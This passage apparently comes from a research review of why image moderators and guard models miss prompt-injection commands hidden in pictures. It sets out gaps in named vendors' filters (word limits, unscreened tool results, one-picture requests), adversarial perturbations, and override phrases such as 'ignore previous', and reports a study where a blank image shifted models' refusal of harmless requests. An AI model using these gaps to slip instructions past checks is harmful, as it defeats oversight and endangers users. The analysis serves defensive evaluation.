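Lv and colleagues' pictures are not addressed to a model, so recall figures such as OpenAI's 16.4% don't measure how often moderators miss hidden instructions. An instruction also doesn't need to be spread over several items. The command on the chalkboard is complete in one photograph, so the ability to connect pictures would not help a moderator find it.

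The argument about separate scores does apply to commands, because it doesn't depend on what the combined meaning is. If a command emerges only when a model reads a picture together with the text beside it, no average or maximum of correct separate scores will reveal it. Models may also be poorly protected against such commands, since the instruction-ranking training that Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar tested did not carry over to commands of this kind.

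Cui and colleagues tested pairs of pictures and prompts addressed to a model, which makes them a closer match than Lv and colleagues' sets. *COMIC* (2026), which proposes a defence, also argues that a harmless-looking request can become unsafe only once the model ties it to a particular part of a picture. But in most of this research the user wants something harmful, and a moderator can look for that intent by reading the picture and the words together. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent. Someone who photographs a street and asks which city it is has given the moderator nothing suspicious to connect with the writing on the chalkboard.

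Sometimes the harm depends on something outside both the picture and the conversation. An instruction to forward the user's latest email is dangerous only if the assistant can access an inbox, so a moderator that checked every picture and message together would still need information about what the assistant can do.

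## The explanation from inputs: the moderator and the model do not read the same thing

A moderator may also receive only part of what the assistant receives. Suppose someone uploads a ten-page report with the street photograph on page six. The application extracts the typed text and sends it to a screening service, which correctly finds nothing wrong with it. But the model receives the whole file, including the photograph with the command on the chalkboard, which the service never checked.

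The moderator can miss an instruction because the application may give it a different version of the user's input than it gives the model. Let x be everything the user supplies, a(x) the version prepared for the moderator, and b(x) the version prepared for the model. The moderator returns f(a(x)), and the model responds with g(b(x)). If a(x) leaves out something that b(x) includes, the moderator can't detect it. Even if a(x) and b(x) are identical, f and g are different networks with different training, so a picture that barely affects one may strongly affect the other.

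On this view, a pass from the moderator is weak evidence about what the model will do, however accurate the moderator is. The view is least convincing for overt content such as a bloody photograph, which a moderator and a vision-language model will usually interpret the same way because both have learned to recognise blood. They overlap much less on written commands, which models learn to follow but most moderators never learn to detect.

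### What the vendors' filters leave out

AWS states that its content filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in a picture. For written commands, this is the most important limit on Amazon's service. One hundred words is enough for a chalkboard, but a screenshot of an email thread or a photographed page of a contract often has several hundred, and a vision-language model may read them all. If the filter passes such a picture, it has checked only the opening of the text. The limit is most serious for assistants that work from screenshots, because nearly all of those pictures are full of words.

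A customer might try to close the gap with text extraction, which reads the visible words in a picture so that a text filter can check them. Amazon's tool for this has the same limit of 100 words per picture, according to AWS's *text detection* page. The guardrail may use that tool internally, though the matching limit doesn't prove it.

AWS seems to have documented the word limit only recently, though the limit itself may be older. The copy of the guardrail page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud lacks the sentence about 100 words and still names an older image generator in its sample code.

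Amazon's guardrails can also miss pictures that the user did not upload. When an assistant browses the web or opens attachments, it receives the material as a tool result, the data a program returns when the model calls it. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, which covers the company's standard method for conversing with a model, states that a guardrail attached to the conversation does not evaluate tool results. In an indirect prompt injection, the command may well arrive in a tool result. The guardrail would then check the user's innocent question and skip the picture. Customers who know about this gap can submit the picture to the guardrail in a separate call.

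Developers can accidentally narrow the check further. Once they mark any part of a message for evaluation, the guardrail skips most of what they left unmarked. AWS suggests using marking to check only the latest message in a conversation. If a developer marked the typed question but forgot the photograph beside it, the content filter would presumably skip the photograph.

Google's Model Armor has tighter limits on pictures. Google Cloud states that its direct methods accept one picture per request and do not screen a picture sent together with text. To check both the street photograph and "Which city is this?", a developer has to make two requests. Each returns a separate verdict, so the application can miss harm that arises only from the combination.

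Model Armor also doesn't screen pictures embedded in files. It extracts and checks the text of a PDF, a Word document or a set of slides, so it can examine a command typed on a slide but not a photograph of the same command. Scanned documents are probably the most common case, since scanners usually save each page as a picture. To have these pictures screened, an application has to extract them and submit them one at a time.

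Finally, Model Armor checks each turn of a conversation separately. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* advises customers to submit only the newest message, without the history. The model usually receives the history again with every turn. Suppose a user uploads the street photograph and, three messages later, types "now do what the board says". Model Armor would check that sentence without the picture it refers to. Under a rule like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, that sentence also authorizes the model to follow the instructions on the chalkboard.

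All of this applies to customers who call Model Armor directly from their own programs, which is the only way to have it screen pictures. Google also offers six built-in connections between Model Armor and other products. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, five check only text, and the one for Gemini Enterprise checks text and documents. Model Armor is a default part of Gemini Enterprise, but this connection doesn't screen pictures uploaded there. Google may screen them in some other way. The built-in connections can block a request themselves, but customers who screen pictures have to write the blocking code themselves.

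Other companies' connections can be just as narrow. Kong sells gateway software that sits between applications and AI models. Its *AI GCP Model Armor* page says the plug-in inspects only chat prompts and replies.

An application can easily mistake a missing verdict for a pass. Google's Model Armor screens pictures only through its multi-region endpoints for the US and the EU. In a region without support, a request with a picture returns a result marked as a failure. Since September 2025, Model Armor has also skipped files and text larger than 4 MB. A program that blocks only when it receives a positive match would let all of this through. AWS caps screening at 25 pictures a second by default and doesn't let customers change the cap, so a product that exceeds it has to make uploads wait or let some through unchecked.

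Google Cloud's release notes up to 21 October 2026 list no change to the picture limits, and picture screening is still in preview. But such limits can change quickly. Google raised the text limit of its prompt-injection filter from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 65,536 in August 2026. Other vendors already accept more. According to Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails*, its service takes text and up to five pictures per request.

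| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Google Model Armor, direct methods | Oracle guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures per request | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Text and picture in one request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Formats | PNG, JPEG | PNG, JPEG, BMP | PNG, JPEG, WebP |
| Largest picture | 4 MB and 8,000 × 8,000 pixels | 4 MB | 170 megapixels |

As Llama Guard 4's results showed, accepting several items together doesn't guarantee that a service relates them to one another.

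### Two copies of one picture

Limits on size and format can also lead developers to alter pictures to fit them. A photograph from a phone can exceed 4 MB, so the application might shrink or compress a copy for the moderator and send the original to the model. The two systems would then read different versions of the photograph.

Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. Suppose the street photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the letters on the chalkboard are 40 pixels tall. In a copy 1,000 pixels wide, the letters are 10 pixels tall and probably still readable, but at 250 pixels wide they are less than 3 pixels tall and look like a smudge. Compression discards detail that people rarely notice, but heavy compression can also smear small lettering.

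Losing detail can reveal hidden content, as when blurring made concealed slurs easier for both people and Q16 to detect. An operator therefore can't assume that either the larger or the smaller copy is safer to screen.

The obvious precaution is to resize and convert the picture first, then screen the exact file that will go to the model. This is fairly easy on Amazon's service. AWS limits pictures sent to a model to 3.75 MB and 8,000 pixels a side, so any picture small enough for the model is small enough for the filter. AWS's *BedrockRuntime / Client / converse_stream* reference lists GIF and WebP as input formats for the model, but the filter supports neither. A developer can convert those files to PNG and send the PNG to both the filter and the model.

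OpenAI's inline scores also keep developers from accidentally screening one version of an input and sending another, at least for text, because the scores cover the same request that the model answers. However, they arrive too late to stop the model from processing the input.

Screening the final file doesn't remove every difference, because the model's own software prepares the picture again after receiving it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, gave several open models the same white picture. It took up 260 tokens, or input entries, in Gemma-3-12B and 3,331 in InternVL3.5-8B. With a real photograph, a difference that large would probably affect how much small detail reaches the model. A developer who rents a model usually can't access the picture in its final form, so only the company that runs the model could screen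 it.

### The same pixels, different responses

The moderator and the model can respond very differently even when they receive identical pixels. Small perturbations are the main example. Let d be a change to a picture x that a person would not notice. The moderator's scores f(x + d) may stay close to f(x) while the model's response g(x + d) differs greatly from g(x).

A photograph with a million pixels consists of three million numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A network's output can depend on all of them, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. The network's parameters determine which changes add up. Training adjusts the moderator's parameters to match its labels and the model's parameters to produce good answers. Neither process penalises disagreement between f and g, so nothing in training makes the two sensitive to the same changes.

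The idea goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that small perturbations could make image classifiers mislabel pictures, as *Old Tricks, New Models* recounts. Those perturbations misled the classifier itself, whereas here the moderator can classify the altered photograph correctly. The photograph still shows a street with no blood or nudity, so a good moderator should give it the same scores as before. Developers want this stability, and increasing it would not help moderators detect that the model is about to behave differently.

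Commercial moderators do not fully achieve that stability, since *Old Tricks, New Models* found that slight alterations can change their verdicts on unsafe pictures.

The moderator and the model can be partly connected. Researchers have found that a change that affects one network sometimes affects another, though much less reliably when the networks differ in design or training data. If the moderator were built on the same encoder as the model, a perturbation would be more likely to move the moderator's embedding. But its scores would change only if the embedding moved in a direction that one of its categories responds to, and there is no particular reason to expect a change that makes a model more likely to forward an email to resemble violence or nudity.

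This reasoning shows that such changes can exist and why a moderator may pass them, but not how common they are among the pictures people upload. The documented input limits are a better place to start for anyone worried about everyday failures, because they apply to ordinary screenshots and PDFs.

### A picture with nothing in it

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested an even simpler case, a plain white picture. They collected 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about inventing an online persona for a prank, and 655 harmful requests. None of the requests mentioned a picture. The researchers sent each request to 17 open models, first on its own and then with the white picture attached. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Five of the models were tested with their reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings.

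A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just have become more reluctant to answer anything. To separate the two, the researchers borrowed a measure from signal detection theory. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, its refusal threshold is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and larger shares give larger values. A lower c means that the model refuses more across the two sets. The difference z(H) − z(F) measures how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

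The white picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter. Its refusals rose from 40% to 74% of harmless requests and from 90% to 97% of harmful ones, and its c fell from −0.52 to −1.25. One version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, became looser. Its refusals fell from 21% to 5% of harmless requests and from 62% to 29% of harmful ones.

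In all 14 settings where the picture clearly changed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, the two rose or fell together. The picture mostly changed how often models refused in general, and had a smaller effect on how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

The picture's content hardly mattered. Across the 22 settings, the effects of an ordinary photograph and the white picture had a correlation of 0.97. The picture's size made little difference to the direction of the effect or, in most settings, to its strength. The researchers also tried neutral text of the same length in 15 settings where the picture had a clear effect. The text didn't reproduce the effect in 11 of them. In the other four, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the picture from that of the added length.

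In most of the tests, the picture came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the picture could not affect how they encoded the request, only the later processing that produced the answer. The researchers measured the average change that the picture made to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state just before the answer began. When they added that change to 100 harmless requests sent without a picture, refusals rose from 44 to 65. With a random change of the same size, there were 39 refusals. The researchers could not explain why some models become stricter and others looser.

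These results show that a moderator can judge a picture correctly and the picture can still change what the model does. A white picture has nothing in it to label, perceive or combine. To block pictures that have this effect, a moderator would have to block ordinary photographs too. The results don't measure how models respond to hidden instructions, because nobody hid anything in these pictures.

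The experiment used open models without external filters, so products with additional safeguards may behave differently. It also counted refusals without checking whether the answers that replaced them were harmful, so the fall in refusals is the most an attacker could have gained. Developers may find that a refusal rate measured on text alone does not hold once a user attaches a picture. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with a blank picture, on both harmless and harmful requests.

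## Would adding the missing category be enough

A vendor that blamed the misses on its labels would add a category for instructions, collect examples and retrain its moderator. How much that would help depends on what else is wrong, because the retrained moderator would still miss patterns that the encoder loses and pages that the application never sends it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a commercial image moderator before and after it gained such a category. The closest substitute is a test by Qu and colleagues, who ran the same hate messages through each moderator twice, once displayed openly and once hidden in ordinary scenes.

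### The same messages, open and concealed

If a moderator misses a slur printed in plain letters, concealment can't be to blame. Let r₁ be the share of messages that a moderator flags in the open, and r₂ the share that it flags after concealment. The share it misses after concealment then splits into two parts:

1 − r₂ = (1 − r₁) + (r₁ − r₂)

The first part is what the moderator was missing anyway, and the second is what concealment added.

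OpenAI's moderator flagged 4.3% of the open slurs and phrases and 0.8% of the concealed ones, so concealment raised its miss rate by only 3.5 percentage points, from 95.7% to 99.2%. Q16 flagged 69.6% of the open ones and 20.9% of the concealed ones, so its miss rate rose by 48.7 points, from 30.4% to 79.1%.

| Moderator and type of message | Flagged in the open | Flagged when concealed | Missed in the open | Added by concealment | Concealment's share of the misses |
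|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, slurs | 4.3% | 0.8% | 95.7 | 3.5 | 4% |
| OpenAI, symbols | 2.6% | 1.0% | 97.4 | 1.6 | 2% |
| Microsoft, pictures with text, slurs | 21.7% | 0.2% | 78.3 | 21.5 | 22% |
| Microsoft, pictures with text, symbols | 43.6% | 0.2% | 56.4 | 43.4 | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker, slurs | 65.2% | 3.3% | 34.8 | 61.9 | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker, symbols | 23.1% | 3.6% | 76.9 | 19.5 | 20% |
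| Q16, slurs | 69.6% | 20.9% | 30.4 | 48.7 | 62% |
| Q16, symbols | 84.6% | 24.5% | 15.4 | 60.1 | 80% |

Microsoft's service detected 17 of 39 symbols when they were not concealed, but when they were, it detected them in only about one picture in 500. Concealment therefore accounts for less than half of the misses, even though it removed nearly all of the service's ability to detect the symbols.

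Stable Diffusion's checker looks for a short list of mostly sexual concepts, yet it flagged 15 of the 23 open slurs. CLIP responds to printed words, so perhaps it places obscene words close to sexual concepts. Whatever the reason, the lack of a hate category can't explain why the checker missed nearly all of the same slurs when they were concealed. Its results on slurs support the explanation from perception more than we would expect from its list of concepts.

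Adding a hate category should help OpenAI's moderator catch open slurs, but it may not recover 95.7 points of the misses on concealed ones. Microsoft's service missed nearly all the concealed messages despite having a hate category. Giving OpenAI's moderator a perfect encoder and leaving its categories alone would gain about 3.5 points, since the moderator would then do as well on concealed slurs as it does on open ones. A moderator can have both a missing category and a poor encoder, and fixing only one may achieve very little.

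There is good reason to blame OpenAI's labels for the moderator's failure on the open messages. In the same study, GPT-4o, the model behind the moderator, flagged all 62 of them, while the moderator flagged only one phrase and one symbol. GPT-4o's perfect score overstates how well it detects hateful messages in general, because Qu and colleagues started with 25 phrases and 45 symbols and dropped the ones GPT-4o didn't consider hateful. But this selection hardly affects the comparison, because GPT-4o could still recognise the messages the moderator missed.

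Gemini 2 was not used to choose the messages. It flagged 87% of the open slurs but only 3% of the concealed ones, so concealment accounts for 84 of the 97 percentage points it missed on concealed slurs. For a general model, which has no fixed list of categories, nearly all of the failure seems to come from not perceiving the hidden message.

These results rely on only 62 open messages, made up of 23 slurs and phrases and 39 symbols. OpenAI's 4.3% is one phrase out of 23. Q16 flagged 16 of the 23, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 84%. At the low end, concealment would account for just over a third of its misses instead of 62%. The finding for symbols is firmer. Q16 flagged 33 of the 39, and concealment explains most of its misses anywhere in the 95% interval (70% to 93%). But the 39 pictures show only 18 different symbols, so the real uncertainty is larger than that interval.

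The open set also has no harmless counterpart. Qu and colleagues measured false alarms on hidden digits, but not on harmless words in plain letters. If a moderator reacts to any large lettering, its score on the open slurs would overstate how well it recognizes slurs.

Microsoft's results suggest that adding a category would not be enough. Its service for pictures with text has a hate category but still missed 18 of the 23 open slurs and 22 of the 39 open symbols. The version for pictures alone missed all 23 slurs and 34 of the symbols. Microsoft defines its picture categories mostly by what a picture depicts, so its training pictures may have included few printed words.

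### Vendors that already have the category

Hate messages are meant for people, so the comparison with hidden instructions is only an analogy. A few vendors offer a category for instructions addressed to a model, but their support for pictures is limited.

AWS announced in March 2025 that customers could apply its image filters to every category, including prompt attack. According to AWS's current guide, the prompt attack category covers images in only four regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In eight other regions, where image screening is in preview, customers can screen images only for hate, insults, sexual content and violence.

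Customers in the four regions can also easily leave the category off. In AWS's sample configuration, the first four categories apply to both text and pictures, while misconduct and prompt attack apply to text only. A guardrail copied from the sample would check the street photograph for violence but not the chalkboard for commands.

The category also requires input tags, which mark the part of the input that came from the user. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the filter needs these tags because a developer's standing instruction can look much like an attack. For example, a developer might tell the model that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker might tell it that it is a chemistry expert. If a developer calls a model through AWS's basic methods and forgets the tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all. AWS's example shows the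 tags around typed text.

AWS defines prompt attacks as "user prompts", which fits direct attacks better than indirect ones. In its example of prompt injection, a bank's customer tells the assistant to ignore everything earlier and explain how to bake a pizza. But the person who uploads the street photograph isn't attacking anyone, and the chalkboard has no instruction to ignore the developer. The filter might still catch the command on the chalkboard, but the definition is no guarantee that it will.

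Microsoft's definition fits better. Prompt Shields, its filter for prompt injection, has a part for instructions that a third party plants in documents, emails or web pages. In one of Microsoft's examples, a line in a document tells the assistant to announce a security breach on the company blog. The same line on a chalkboard in a picture would fit the definition just as well.

However, Prompt Shields seems to work only on text. Microsoft's guide to the feature never mentions pictures, and *Content Safety Service*, Microsoft's reference for a 2024 preview of the interface, describes the method as analysing "text prompt injection attacks". Microsoft does not state outright that Prompt Shields can't read pictures, but a customer would be unwise to assume that it can.

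Google Cloud says Model Armor checks both a picture's visual content and the text in it for embedded threats, sensitive data and policy violations. A written command could well count as an embedded threat. But Google defines prompt injection as special commands within "the text input", so it is unclear how far the injection filter applies to words in a picture.

Google's advice on thresholds suggests that false alarms are a problem in this category. Google recommends starting the injection filter at the medium threshold, or at the high threshold for applications like Gemini Enterprise to avoid false alarms. In its 2026 release notes, Google Cloud announced several improvements to the filter, including a new model trained to produce fewer false positives, but gave no error rates.

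Oracle has added pictures to its content moderation, including screenshots and pictures with embedded text. The announcement doesn't extend Oracle's separate guardrail for prompt injection to pictures.

According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, Azure customers can define their own categories, upload examples and train the service to detect similar content in pictures as well as text, so they don't have to wait for Microsoft to add the missing category. Outside the cloud companies, *Protect* (2025) describes a guard model for text, pictures and audio that has prompt injection as one of its four categories.

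The new category would be hard to define, because street signs, recipes, forms and worksheets all contain written instructions. A moderator that flagged all of them would be useless. A label based on the picture alone also can't show whether the user wants the instructions followed. In one experiment in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), the researchers changed only whether the user permitted or prohibited the operation described on a page. When given a picture of the page, Google's Gemini always carried out the operation if the user had permitted it and rarely did if the user had prohibited it.

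There appears to be no independent measurement of how well Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's service finds instructions in pictures. AWS advertises that its service blocks 88% of harmful content, but gives no separate figure for prompt attacks. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reported the figure as 88% accuracy, although it doesn't measure false alarms.

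### Reading the words out of the picture

Extracting the text from a picture can work around the missing picture category, because a text filter can then check the words much as if someone had typed them. Google's tool for finding personal data in pictures works this way, according to Google Cloud's *Image inspection and redaction*. Invariant Labs, which makes security tools for AI agents, documents a function that extracts the text so that a developer can pass it to a prompt injection detector.

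With the street photograph, the extraction software would return the café's instruction to answer only in capital letters, perhaps along with the café's name and a number plate. The filter would then classify text, which is what its developers trained it on, and the wet pavement and parked van would not affect the result.

Extraction would also let OpenAI's moderator apply its text-only categories. The words on the "how to shoplift" poster, for example, would get a real score for illicit content. Hate is also a text-only category, so extraction would probably catch many of the 22 open slurs that the moderator missed. It would not help with the symbols, most of which contain no words.

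The published results for legible commands are encouraging. *MPIDetector* (2026) reports a test of a very simple version, in which software extracted the text and searched it for phrases from a fixed list, such as "ignore previous" and "system prompt". On injections in pictures, it had a recall of 88.3% and an overall accuracy of 92.4%. That recall must depend heavily on how many of the test's attacks used stock phrases. The filter could miss the command on the chalkboard, which contains neither of those phrases, and could wrongly flag a photographed news article about prompt injection, which might well contain both. A trained text filter should handle both cases better, though it would also make errors.

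Text extraction makes mistakes, especially with handwriting or odd angles, but they may matter less than expected. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tested models on 89 documents containing planted instructions, each presented in three forms. Models carried out the instructed operation 71.0% of the time from the original text, 41.8% of the time from text that software had extracted from a picture of the page, and 1.1% of the time from the picture itself. Correcting the extraction errors within the planted instruction raised the 41.8% figure by only 3.3 points, too little to rule out chance. If a model can act on a garbled command, a good text filter has a chance of recognising it.

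Some applications give the model the extracted text to help it read a document. In this experiment, that text was far more dangerous than the picture, which fits the finding by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues that models tend to follow typed instructions over pictured ones. A developer who adds text extraction as a safeguard should send the text only to the filter, or at least wait until the filter has cleared it before giving it to the model.

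Extracted text also has to go to a filter that has a category for instructions. According to Microsoft, Azure's service for pictures with text has an option to extract up to 1,000 characters from a picture, which is enough for a chalkboard. But the service then scores the words for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it could transcribe the command perfectly and still have no category for it. A developer could extract the text separately and submit it to Prompt Shields, which has the right category but apparently can't accept pictures. Amazon's prompt-attack filter accepts pictures directly but processes only the first 100 words in each.

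A better text filter would make no difference when the content isn't in legible words, because the filter judges only the text that software extracts from the picture. If the picture has no recognisable letters, the software extracts nothing and the filter has nothing to judge. This is presumably what would happen with a slur made of rooftops and shadows. If a small perturbation alters a photograph but leaves its visible wording alone, the software should extract the same text as it would from the original, and the filter should give the same verdict.

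Extracting text could help with only some cases of combined meaning. The scattered pills, the empty bottle and the man lying down include no words to extract, apart from whatever is on the bottle's label. But the penicillin box and the penicillin-allergy bracelet both carry text, and a filter could notice the conflict if it received both texts together.

### Which fault in which moderator

The evidence suggests that missing labels are the immediate cause of the OpenAI moderator's failures. It has no category for hate or instructions in pictures, and it missed nearly all the messages even when they were plainly visible. Concealment could barely lower such a low score, so comparing results for visible and concealed messages can't show whether its encoder could handle concealed ones if the category existed.

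A failure to perceive the hidden message better explains the misses by Q16, and by Stable Diffusion's checker on slurs, because both flagged most of the messages when they were shown openly but missed them when they were concealed. Microsoft's service for pictures with text has trouble both perceiving and categorizing the messages. A better-trained category would help it flag open slurs, but probably not concealed ones unless the encoder changed too.

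Amazon's filter is the most interesting to test because customers can switch its prompt-attack category for pictures on and off. A tester could show the filter a set of commands, each in both open and concealed form, along with harmless text in the same two forms to measure false alarms. If the missing category is the whole problem, switching it on should raise recall about equally for open and concealed commands. If the filter also has trouble perceiving concealed commands, recall should rise mainly for the open ones.

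Giving the same pictures to an assistant in a closed test environment would also test the explanation from inputs. If the assistant followed a hidden instruction that the classifier missed, that would show that the two differ in what they can detect. An instruction that neither can read is a much smaller worry. The tester would need about 320 different instructions to estimate a recall of 70% to within five points either way. Putting 23 instructions into hundreds of scenes would not be enough, because a classifier that misses an instruction in one scene may miss it in all of them.

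Researchers have already worked out suitable measures. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on instructions injected into screenshots, measures recall and false alarms separately. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) divides a guardrail's failures into failures to detect an injection, to read it and to locate it. That division would be useful here because a filter can block the right picture for the wrong reason, as Q16 may have done with many of the concealed slurs.

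## Would a vision-language guard model close the gap, and at what cost

Instead of adding a category to an old moderator, an operator could replace it with a guard model that reads the writing on the chalkboard and compares it with a written policy. Makers of guard models argue that this removes the main weakness of conventional moderators. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of those moderators' errors to predefined categories and to training that picks up visual features without reasoning about what they mean. But a guard model takes in pictures through the same kind of encoder as other vision-language models, raises false alarms of its own, and usually costs more to run.

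### From a picture and a policy to a verdict

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, write a guard model as a function

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

where x is the input (a picture, text or both), G is the policy, y is the verdict of safe or unsafe, c is the list of categories violated, and e is a written explanation. A conventional moderator has no G. Its policy is whatever its training labels taught it.

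In *SingGuard*, the policy is a list of rules in ordinary language. In its slowest mode, the guard describes the content, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives its verdict. If an operator has one rule against graphic violence and another against written commands addressed to an AI assistant, the guard should mark the violence rule as not hit and the command rule as hit for the street photograph. If the operator deletes the command rule, the guard should pass the photograph, because SingGuard is designed to treat a risk that no active rule covers as safe. The operator can add a rule against commands without retraining the guard, but has to think of the rule first.

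A written rule can also include exceptions. The guard can receive the user's message along with the picture, so a rule could allow printed instructions that the user has asked the assistant to follow, such as those on a worksheet, and still flag instructions in a street photo that the user hasn't asked it to follow.

The explanations are useful to a human reviewer, but they are weak evidence of how the guard reached its verdict. Zhu, Wen and colleagues made training data for their guard by giving larger models each item with its correct label and asking them to justify it, so the guard learned from explanations written to fit a known answer. The SingGuard team ran into a related problem, because the reasoning their model wrote after an initial "safe" or "unsafe" might merely defend that word. They responded by rewarding the final answer during reinforcement learning (training that rewards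 good outputs) while leaving the first word out of the update.

### Rules that change after training

Some guard models can read and reason but still have, in effect, a fixed list of categories. Xu and colleagues tested one of them, LLaVAGuard, on picture sets that each covered one kind of unsafe content. It was right on 92% of the pornography set and 91% of the cigarette set, but on 0% of the weapon set. Azure's moderation service, which isn't a guard model, scored similarly, with 88% on pornography and 0% on weapons.

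Xu and colleagues' guard, SafeVision, takes its policy at run time and scored 99% on the weapon set. Its training data already had a category for weapons, so this score is weak evidence that it can follow new rules. They also tested eight categories that they describe as new, giving each model a written definition and four worked examples in text. SafeVision did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o, and much better than LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3. But two of the eight categories, guns and cocaine, are close to the "weapons and substance abuse" category in SafeVision's training data. A smaller version of SafeVision tended to fall back on its trained categories regardless of the new definitions, so following a policy may require a larger and slower model.

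Later work found the same weakness more widely. *SingGuard* cites earlier evidence that guards trained on one fixed policy can overfit its rules and do worse under new ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes teaching a guard to understand unsafe content before teaching it to apply policies, and reports that this handles policy changes better than earlier methods that used only supervised training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on pictures whose correct verdict depends on the rules in force. The models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy, so better perception would not correct this failure.

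SingGuard's developers measured how much their training helps by comparing the guard with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, on items whose correct verdict either stayed the same or changed under new rules.

| Correct verdict under the default rules, then the new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast mode | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, then unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe, then safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
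| Unsafe, then safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe, then unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 72.0% | 74.2% |

Adding a rule against written commands falls under the fourth row, because it turns previously acceptable pictures into violations. SingGuard enforced new restrictions of this kind 57% of the time at best, which is 19 points better than the general model but still far from reliable. The new rules covered topics such as health and legal advice, so the figure may not apply to a rule about commands.

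A guard should also ignore changes to its rules that don't alter their meaning. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guarding with Judgment* by reordering or renumbering the rules. Their guard, JudiAct, chose the right action both before and after the change about 89% of the time.

### Two large evaluations

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 1.5 million items and trained guards of three sizes on it. For each item, the guard judges a picture, a user's request about a picture, or an assistant's reply on a five-step scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. They compared their guards with ten others on seven outside tests involving pictures. Their largest guard had the highest average F1 score, 79.7. The best guard from another team scored 75.6, Llama Guard 4 scored 45.1, and Llama Guard 3 Vision had the lowest score, 28.7.

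The team that ran the comparison also built the winning guard, which had a small advantage. It returns a continuous risk score, so the researchers could set a separate threshold for each test that came with validation data, which isn't possible with a guard that outputs only yes or no.

The averages also don't show how much the guards depend on text. Many still screen pictures poorly without the accompanying request. The largest SafeAtlas guard scored 94.1 on VLGuard, which includes users' requests, but 71.7 on the LLaVAGuard test set, which labels pictures alone. On the LLaVAGuard set, Llama Guard 4 scored 18.3 and Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.

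Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, assembled about 184,000 items from 37 sources, covering text, pictures, audio and video. They tested seven general models and eight dedicated guards, and combined three scores for each:

balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

The safety score measures how well a model catches harmful content, and the utility score measures how often it allows ordinary questions. The reliability score falls when a model flags harmless items that resemble attacks, or items whose content the researchers blanked out. The overall score is the product of all three, so a model can't do well by flagging everything.

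The best balanced score was 91.9, for MiMo-V2.5, a general model with 311 billion parameters and no special training as a guard. The worst was 32.3, for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which flagged 99% of the items whose pictures the researchers had replaced with blanks. The top dedicated guard, Zhu, Wen and colleagues' OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0 because it raised few false alarms. Its safety score was only 67.1, so it lets through more unsafe content than its balanced score suggests.

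Neither evaluation lists a test made of pictures with a word or symbol hidden in the scene. Three parts of *Omni-UBench* come closest. SIUO pairs a harmless picture with a harmless text that together imply something unsafe. MML contains pictures with harmful requests written in scrambled form, and the 15 models caught 43% of them on average. RTVLM contains pictures with text written to make a model drop its safety rules. It is the closest match to hidden instructions because the text is addressed to a model, though the attacker is the user and the test wasn't designed to hide the text from people.

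The table sets two of these results beside the rate at which models flagged harmless pictures accompanied by wording typical of attacks.

| Model | Implied harm caught (SIUO) | Attack text in pictures caught (RTVLM) | Harmless pictures with suspicious wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 60% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 69% | 37% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 99% | 74% |
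| MultiGuard | 51% | 100% | 84% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 44% | 3% |
| Average of all 15 models | 39% | 68% | 46% |

MultiGuard's perfect score on attack text means little, because it also flagged most of the harmless pictures. No model that wrongly flagged fewer than 30% of the harmless pictures caught more than 66% of the attack text. Those pictures were deliberately difficult, so ordinary uploads should cause fewer false alarms. Even so, these models can't yet reliably distinguish an attack from harmless text with similar wording, despite being able to read a picture and reason about it.

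### What a guard inherits from its encoder

A guard model answers the explanation from labels fairly well, because a new rule can stand in for a missing category. It can also help with combined meanings. On *SingGuard*'s own test of attacks, many of which split a harmful request between a picture and a text, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 27% and SingGuard-8B caught 92%, with 89% of its flags correct. (SingGuard's developers had used the same kind of splitting to make training data, so some of the gain may come from familiarity.)

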